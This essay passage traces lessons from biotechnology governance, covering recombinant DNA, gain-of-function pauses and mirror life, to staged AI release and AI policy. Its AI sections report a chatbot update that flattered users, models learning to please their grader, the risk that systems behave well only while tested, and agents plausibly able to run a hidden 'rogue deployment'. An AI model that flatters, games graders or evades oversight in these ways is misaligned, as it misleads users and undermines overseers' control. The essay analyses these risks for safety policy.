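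However, NIH had better evidence than the clean record. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain most researchers used was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears in a maximum-containment laboratory by exposing mice to bacteria that carried genes from a mouse virus. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Other scientists disputed how far anyone could generalise from one virus, but the experiment was a deliberate search for harm rather than an observation that none had happened.

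Relaxing the rules for ordinary experiments looks like good learning. NIH did it gradually, kept stricter requirements for dangerous pathogens, and could have tightened the rules again if something had gone wrong. But it would have been wrong to conclude that biological research in general was safe. In 1978 a smallpox virus killed a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and no gene splicing was involved. Public debate had focused on what was new, but the virus that escaped from the university building was old and well understood.

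### People outside the agreement

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. A 1972 treaty had banned them, and Rice University reports that people at the time thought it had largely settled the matter. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in those years. It set up Biopreparat, which looked civilian and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on bad meat.

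This is serious evidence that Asilomar did not make the world safe from biotechnology, though its organisers never claimed it had. The narrower implication for transfer is that reaching agreement with colleagues who wanted the same thing gave the scientists no practice at detecting or stopping people who only pretended to agree.

Even in the United States, NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding money, so they bound institutions that took its grants, while private companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977, several members of Congress tried to extend the rules to everyone, but many scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed.

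Other critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. Russo, writing in the magazine The Scientist 25 years later, called those who met at Asilomar an "elite group". NIH later added more outsiders, and from 1978 local committees had to include members with no other tie to the institution. Cambridge residents understood the issue well enough to make workable rules, which supports the critics' view that wider participation was possible. It is harder to say whether this would have produced different rules, since the Cambridge panel ended up close to NIH's position.

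### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, a harder case tested the local committees, the containment levels and the habit of pausing. Two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one at the University of Wisconsin, had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus might one day cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that an accident, or someone who copied the work, could start one.

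The Wisconsin university's biosafety committee had approved the research beforehand. It had checked whether the laboratory could contain the organism, as such committees had done since 1976. The committees had no remit to decide whether anyone should make such a virus or publish how, and they had little experience with such questions. Their procedure had carried over intact to a larger risk that it did not fit.

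The practice of pausing research carried over more readily. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the US government's biosecurity advisers compared the situation with Asilomar. The pause ended up lasting a year. The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories with long experience of containment, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax.

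| Start of pause | Who asked for it or ordered it | Work affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Eleven scientists | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Containment rules in 1975–76 |
| 2012 | About 40 flu researchers | Making bird flu spread more easily | Researchers resumed after a year |
| 2014 | US government | Federally funded work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Case-by-case review from 2017 |
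| 2025 | US president | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" | New policy due within 120 days |

The 2014 pause affected roughly twenty projects, and NIH later let about half of them resume. In Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, an article in the magazine Noema, the security researcher Filippa Lentzos recalls that "a whole bunch of things got published" when the pause ended in 2017, and suspects that work had continued in the background. Some of that work may have been legitimate, because the pause covered only federal funding and had exemptions. Still, the 2014 pause is a less reassuring precedent than the one in 1974, when researchers were waiting for a meeting a few months away and expected to resume their experiments.

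By 2025, the dispute over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory had made the subject far more political. Officials had spent years writing a broader policy on risky pathogen research, and it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order stopped federal funding in countries such as China and Iran for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. It suspended this funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That summer NIH told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, but the White House missed its September deadline for the new policy.

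The order also called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, the gap that Congress had failed to close in 1977. A related gap was still open in mid-2026. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for groups working on catastrophic biological risks, describes an open letter that urged Congress to require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The heads of major AI companies signed the letter.

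NIH and the local biosafety committees are still involved in this dispute. Since June 2025, NIH has required the committees to publish their meeting minutes, which makes them more open to outsiders than they were in the 1970s. But fifty years of reviewing mostly harmless experiments did not produce an agreed way to decide which dangerous ones are worth doing, and governments have repeatedly stopped dangerous work before looking for a rule to judge it by.

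### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Chemists make individual mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could be useful in medicines. Some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror cell. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team with that aim, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

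In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the natural predators that keep bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species. They thought that the capability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away, and that research on individual mirror molecules could continue.

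As in 1974, prominent scientists used the journal Science to ask for a halt to work that some of them had planned to do. But Berg's group had wanted time to devise precautions, while Adamala and colleagues concluded that no precautions would be good enough. They considered and rejected both of the Asilomar methods, sealed laboratories and organisms designed to die outside them. They wrote that accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories, and that once someone had made a safe version, others could remove the safeguards.

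This is an unexpected form of transfer. Scientists had little evidence in 1975 of how containment fails. Decades of practice gave them that evidence, and they used it to argue against relying on containment for mirror life, a worse risk. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, told Zadeh that "perfect biocontainment is a myth".

The warning has critics. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror organisms would compete badly because most of the world's food suits ordinary life. The signatories reply that there would be enough food they could use, and that having few predators could make up for slow growth. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, says the campaign is beginning to resemble "the boy who cried wolf" and distracts from measurable threats.

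If the recombinant DNA episode had produced false reassurance, critics of the mirror-life warning might cite it as the previous false alarm. None of the critics Zadeh quotes does so. Ellington compares mirror life with the transistor, and asks whether anyone should have banned transistors because of what social media later did to young people. A handful of interviews can't show what biologists in general believe, but these give no sign that the relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules in 1978–82 makes people doubt the warning.

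### Institutions or only an example?

The scientists' statements suggest that they drew mainly on Asilomar, and that some did not draw even on that. The main text of the December 2024 warning does not mention the conference. Adamala and colleagues name as an inspiration the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a 2021 code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and American institutions helped develop. Two signatories of the warning, writing for Think Global Health, suggest that rules on dangerous pathogens, invasive species and biological weapons could also serve as inspiration. They think that self-restraint by scientists will not be enough, which is close to what Asilomar's critics said.

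Two months later, in February 2025, some 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. One of them, Kong (2025), wrote in *On Trust* of feeling "the weight of history" and hoping to make a contribution like that of 1975. Kong had thought the meeting might produce an agreement to forgo research on mirror life, but it ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted 27 separate "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the attendees. Nearly 100 people signed one stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

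The anniversary gave the campaign a place to meet and a historical example to cite, and some participants also wanted to copy Asilomar's system of safety rules. They proposed environmental safety levels for organisms released outdoors, modelled on the laboratory levels, and similar tiers of access to data for AI models used in biology. They also discussed biological weapons, which their predecessors had left out. The campaign group GMWatch complained that participants mostly saw danger in "bad actors" outside their own circle. It exempted from this criticism their concern about mirror life, which scientists had already debated before the meeting.

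Some institutions involved in overseeing recombinant DNA have since examined mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Germany's central biosafety committee independently examined the scientists' analysis in 2025. Germany had set up the committee in 1978 to oversee recombinant DNA, so a body created for the smaller risk was available to check claims about the larger one. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences sponsored the 1975 conference, and the National Academies, which include it, held a workshop on mirror life and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). This is weaker evidence of transfer, since the academy was already more than a century old in 1975.

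However, the existing review system did not raise the alarm. Scientists had warned about mirror organisms in Science as early as 1992, yet American, Chinese and European public funders later supported work in that direction. Kate Adamala, who was part of the team funded in 2019, told Zadeh that recognising the danger had been "very gradual". Local committees had little reason to intervene, because the early work involved molecules that could not reproduce. Those who did look ahead tended to do so outside any official process. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) describe a discussion group on the building blocks of mirror life that the five of them had started about five years earlier.

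Today's biosafety staff are not much better placed to decide. At the workshop the University of Kent describes, 125 participants, many of them from university biosafety programmes or federal oversight, voted on whether to prohibit research that aims to create mirror organisms. 27 per cent were in favour, 31 per cent were against, and 42 per cent were unsure. Participants kept returning to the example of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but it had not led them to agree.

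Rules written for recombinant DNA may not fit mirror life. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that oversight based on particular genetic sequences or organisms works badly for artificial cells that belong to no existing category. Mirror life would be an extreme case because it would not descend from any known organism or appear on any list of pathogens.

### What anyone had decided by late 2026

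The method that worked for recombinant DNA was to begin with strict rules, watch what happened and adjust them. In a RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of adaptive governance offers little protection against mirror life, because there would be few reliable early warnings and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. They recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life and seek joint restraint with China.

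Researchers may still be able to test some fears directly, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed questions about mirror life that researchers could test without making a mirror organism or making progress towards one. The most important is whether immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror organism. A reassuring answer would weaken the case for a ban, but it would have to be much more certain than the 1970s evidence on recombinant DNA, because it would be too late to tighten the rules after a release.

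Ireland reported that there was still no moratorium in February 2026, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one. Several American funders had said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the main British public funder had added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Later, the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* called for clear "red lines" well before the technology was feasible. Other later statements listed in GCBR Organization Updates include a British government commitment to work on the risks, and a joint statement by an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation that nobody should ever create such organisms. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still introducing officials to the basic facts.

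The hardest argument is about where to draw the line. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working towards a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could speed up the discovery of medicines, but Glass warns that it would also bring mirror life much closer. Zhu has cautioned against hasty bans. Evans and colleagues propose points at which researchers would pause to deliberate. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, praises this as a procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it takes too little account of people who would want to cause a catastrophe.

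Lentzos wants funders and publishers to enforce a halt, because scientists' careers depend on both. NIH used the same kind of pressure in 1976, when it made grants conditional on following the guidelines. Lentzos concedes that this would stop only "legitimate progress".

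## Releasing AI systems in stages

Scientists who oppose mirror life want nobody to build the first organism, because they doubt that anyone could correct a mistake afterwards. Leading AI companies also warn that their technology could end in catastrophe, but they have mostly built a system, released it, watched what went wrong and applied the lessons to a more capable one. Staged release puts into practice the claim that managing low-stakes risks builds capacity for high-stakes ones. The companies also argued for it in advance, whereas most of the praise for Y2K repairs came after the attacks of 2001.

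### The argument and what it assumes

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed deploying weaker systems first and learning from them, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, the company meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. Gradual deployment would also give governments and the public time to adapt and to write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the reasoning that people prepare better when change is gradual and they have actual AIs to think about.

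OpenAI went further in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which said the company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. In that case, developers could practice for it only by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make each system safe by learning from the one before, and releasing systems helps safety.

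Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version in February 2019 to the largest that November, so it had been cautious while also learning from the releases. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage also thought the new statement biased the company towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

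For staged release to prevent a catastrophe, several things have to be true:

- Progress is gradual, so that each system is only a little more dangerous than the last.
- Failures are visible while they are still small.
- Fixes carry over from one system to the next.
- Developers have time to apply the fixes before the next system arrives.

OpenAI has doubts about some of these. It wrote in 2025 that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In 2023 it expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the early ones were slow, because an AI able to speed up science might also speed up its own development. It added that it would change its plans significantly if the risks of releasing systems came to outweigh the benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed several of the 2025 statement's key assumptions in *On OpenAI's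 Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, but he thought it was a strong document for anyone who accepted them.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, seven weeks after Brundage's criticism, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. For most of them an over-eager chatbot was a nuisance, but the company acknowledged that this behaviour could be dangerous for people who were unwell or had come to depend on the chatbot.

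OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause. Late in training, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

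A simple model shows how a modest change can have a large effect. Suppose training scores each reply as

score = (1 − *w*)*M* + *wU*

where *M* is the main signal, *U* is user feedback and *w* is the weight on feedback. An honest reply earns 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery. The numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, tipped the balance when engineers combined them.

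OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good | None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval, which flattery increases |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the figures |
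| Safety tests | No reported problem | They dealt mostly with malicious users, and with high-stakes topics such as suicide |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned that research into a test that a new version had to pass. Managers trusted a reassuring number over a warning that was harder to quantify, as BP's managers had before the Texas City refinery explosion.

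OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. It then promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

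The programmer Simon Willison had found the first notice thin, but in a short post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, he compared the fuller account to a good engineering report on a service failure. Other developers could learn from it, much as airlines learn from one another's incidents, and they needed to. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem across the industry and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies train models.

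Later models did improve. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. OpenAI wrote and scored this test itself, and a good score does not guarantee good behaviour in long personal conversations. OpenAI also still faced commercial pressure. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said it found no increase in sycophancy in its tests.

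This is a fair example of near transfer. The company had a small failure, built a test for it and did better on the next model. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Any user could notice the flattery, and the company could withdraw the faulty version within days because the model did nothing to prevent this.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think those circumstances will not last. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that until AI systems can overpower humanity, a system with the wrong goals can't do lasting harm, so developers can find the fault and retrain it. Once AI systems are powerful enough, such a system could prevent anyone from correcting it. Developers therefore have to do all their learning on weaker systems, and the methods they develop have to work on the first attempt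 with a more powerful one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

Their objection applies Bostrom's point about learning from extinction to AI, and adds a reason why lessons from weaker systems might not apply to stronger ones. The stronger system differs from the weaker ones in the way that makes it dangerous. It has options that they lacked, and it may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Like the record of a levee that has never met a flood above its design limit, a long record of good behaviour by weak systems could then be little evidence of how the stronger system will behave.

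Probability helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a system is either safe or dangerous, that a safe one passes every test, and that a dangerous one passes each test with probability *q*. After *n* passes,

odds that it is safe = earlier odds × (1/*q*)ⁿ

If dangerous systems sometimes fail tests, passing is evidence that a system is safe. When *q*, the chance that a dangerous system passes a test, is 0.95, a hundred independent passes multiply the odds of safety by about 170. But if a dangerous system always behaves well while it is weak, *q* is 1 and passing doesn't change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect *q* to approach 1 as systems become more capable. Training a model until it passes a test can also raise *q*, because the training might remove only the signs of a fault and not the fault itself.

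Defenders of staged release reply that capability grows by degrees, so no system will go from helpless to unstoppable in one step. Some intermediate systems should be capable enough to attempt something harmful but not capable enough to hide it or succeed. People can study the dangerous trait in those systems and check whether remedies still work as capability increases.

### Weak versions of dangerous traits

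Some of these traits have already appeared. Højmark and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model trained by reward may learn to do what its users want, or it may learn to do whatever seems likely to score well with the grader, the process that rates its replies. These usually coincide in ordinary training, so good behaviour does not reveal which the model has learned. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader more.

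This supports the defenders, because researchers measured a worrying tendency in a model that was too weak to do lasting harm with it. The tendency also resembles the fault in GPT-4o, whose training had rewarded replies that earned approval. But the tendency grew as training went on, and it would make later tests less trustworthy, since a model that fits its answers to its grader's preferences should do well on any task it treats as graded. The experiment followed one run, without the safety training that released models receive, so it can't show how strong the tendency is in products.

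METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, found something closer to the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The small scale is encouraging because it gives companies a small version of the problem to work on, provided they treat it as a warning.

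OpenAI had an experience of this kind in 2026, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, so it paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored access. The tests OpenAI had built for earlier models were inadequate for this one, but its broader practice of starting small, watching closely and being ready to withdraw still worked. Similarly, in South Korea and Singapore, rules for approving diagnostic tests proved more adaptable than fever scanners. The failures also appeared when the model was in use by employees rather than by hundreds of millions of customers, though OpenAI might have begun with internal use even without the flattering update.

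This evidence suggests that *q* is still below 1 for present systems. Nobody can measure *q* for a system that does not exist yet, and the evidence includes only failures that somebody noticed. Defenders of staged release can show that several dangerous traits showed early signs, but not that all such traits will.

### Is progress gradual?

The research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability since 2023 and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three: a general index, a mathematics index, and METR's estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Two straight lines fitted each of these three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

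Progress was therefore gradual for most of the period, with one jump. The jump did not cause a catastrophe, so it does not alone refute the case for staged release. But it came from a new training method, and OpenAI had named new training methods as a reason old lessons might not apply.

The pace increased again as AI took over more of the work of building AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this acceleration. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding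 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for the conclusion. Another METR study from that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports that measurement is also becoming more difficult.

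Even a rough doubling would be a large change for the people involved. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the two growth rates add up:

*g* = *c* + *m*

Here *c* is growth in computing power and *m* is growth in efficiency. If *g* doubles while *c* stays the same, *m* has to rise to *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its original value. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, which follows if computing power grows 50% to 100% as fast as efficiency. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling.

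Researchers find better methods by combining their own work with experiments that need computing power. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the overall gain, so progressing two to three times faster requires working roughly four to nine times faster. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and each new one takes more effort. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Such reports are weak evidence because people judge their own productivity poorly, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on her simplifying assumptions.

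Fortune (2026) reported signs of a similar shift at OpenAI, where the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But it also reported that a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning.

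Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not predicted a substantial one, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.) Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is clearest when the data include models that Anthropic had not released. This complicates the case for staged release, which is supposed to let society learn from each system in turn, because the company may already be using models to speed up its research before the public can learn from them.

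### A threshold at twice the old pace

Companies try to act on what they learn from each stage by setting thresholds, which are capabilities or rates of progress named in advance as reasons for greater caution. According to Cotra, the policy Anthropic put into effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation plausibly explains the increase.

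Anthropic had trouble judging how close it was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report expressed less confidence. It gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure possibly higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

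In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its stock-market filing that month, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models.

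The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3. A company that waits for clear proof that a threshold has been crossed will usually declare it too late for the warning to be of much use, so Anthropic's policy has good reason to count expected progress. The company responded to criticism and gave METR unusual access, which suggests that it was learning to assess itself. However, its public statement in August was more reassuring than its private analysis, and the public found out only because an outside body had read both.

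### Is there time to learn?

Lessons from one system help with the next only if people can draw them in time. Let *G* be the gap in capability between the systems that people can safely learn from and the first that they cannot, and let *r* be the rate of progress. Staged release then requires

*G*/*r* > time to notice a problem + time to understand it + time to fix it

A gap that would have taken two years to cross at the old pace takes one year at twice the pace, and six months if the pace doubles again. The time needed to assess and respond varies widely. OpenAI noticed the flattery in two days and withdrew the update about two days later. METR needed 11 weeks just to assess how fast one company was moving.

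Automation might also shorten the time needed to learn about risks. OpenAI expects AI systems to be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028, and thinks it will need their help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, researchers will learn more in the same time. But they would have to trust the systems that help them, and outside auditors, regulators and legislators would not speed up nearly as much.

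Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI developers must slow down enough to proceed safely, but that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) contrasts this with the longer wait that Amodei wants in law.

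A 14-day wait would have been long enough to catch a fault as obvious as the flattery, but too short for an inquiry like METR's. That inquiry took 77 days, which would just fit into the period proposed for the law. Neither wait stops research, because a company can keep using its older models.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Over recent months, it moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. Companies in the earlier cases seldom made such large sacrifices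 to address dangers that, like this one, had not yet done serious harm.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the gap is so small, a company also can't wait very long on its own. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not react badly at first, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what would happen if a rival took the lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for common rules.

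Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until it could improve its filters against misuse. The pause protects the public from systems that the company can't yet control well enough, but it also stops the public from learning about them. OpenAI anticipated this tension in 2025, when it wrote that it might one day limit some models to trusted users or test them only in secure settings. As a partial solution, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies and giving them access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic has started to do. A few evaluators can investigate deeply, but they can't replace the hundreds of millions of users who noticed within a weekend that ChatGPT had changed.

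### Staff who left

Some people who worked on safety at AI companies think it is falling behind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

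People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and those who stay may know as much and disagree. But their employers have strong commercial reasons to defend their own record. Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because he wrote the safety reports and would have seen how the company assessed its systems. OpenAI can point to the internal model it paused in 2026 as a case when it did slow down. Anthropic's delay and staff transfers came about two months after Coxon resigned, though Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September.

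The departures also reduce capacity directly, because much of what a company learns from releasing one system is in the heads of the people who tested it, investigated its failures and decided what to change. When they leave, the company keeps the tests they wrote but loses some of the judgement that let a few testers notice in April 2025 that something was wrong.

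## Laws and agencies for present AI harms

When experienced safety staff leave an AI company, outsiders have more reason to want a government that can judge the company's systems itself. So far, the AI problems most governments have dealt with are fraud, biased decisions, software flaws and deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). People have argued for about a decade over whether this work also prepares governments for an AI catastrophe, or whether attention to either present harms or catastrophe distracts from the other.

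Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called people focused on near-term AI "presentists" and those focused on long-term AI "futurists". The dispute intensified in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, critics replied that extinction was speculative and that talking about it drew attention away from real harms.

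### Do the two agendas connect?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that present and future problems are connected. The policies and working relationships that people develop now could strongly affect what happens later, and people working on present harms could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those working on long-term risks.

Baum explains how work on today's AI might build capacity for high-stakes risks. Legal scholars and officials who do this work have to learn some of the technical details of AI, and they develop reusable procedures. Their work also creates demand for AI experts in government. Baum expects high private salaries to make those posts hard to fill, but hopes that some experts will accept less money because they want to benefit society. Baum supports this transfer claim with plausible reasoning but no cases.

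The division between near-term and long-term AI risks may be muddled. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that these labels mix up how advanced an AI system is, how soon it affects people, how certain the effects are and how extreme they could be. For example, Bostrom's case for worrying about superhuman AI never depended on its arriving soon, but the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against worrying by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon.

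The claim that managing low-stakes risks builds capacity for high-stakes ones directly compares risks only by severity, and present risks vary widely in severity. A deepfake that tricks one company into paying a false invoice has low stakes, but a flaw in software that runs most of the world's websites could do far more damage.

Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that the two sides can cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step but leave open why it is right. This makes sense when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to specific shared goals and helped prepare the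 way for a treaty in 1972.

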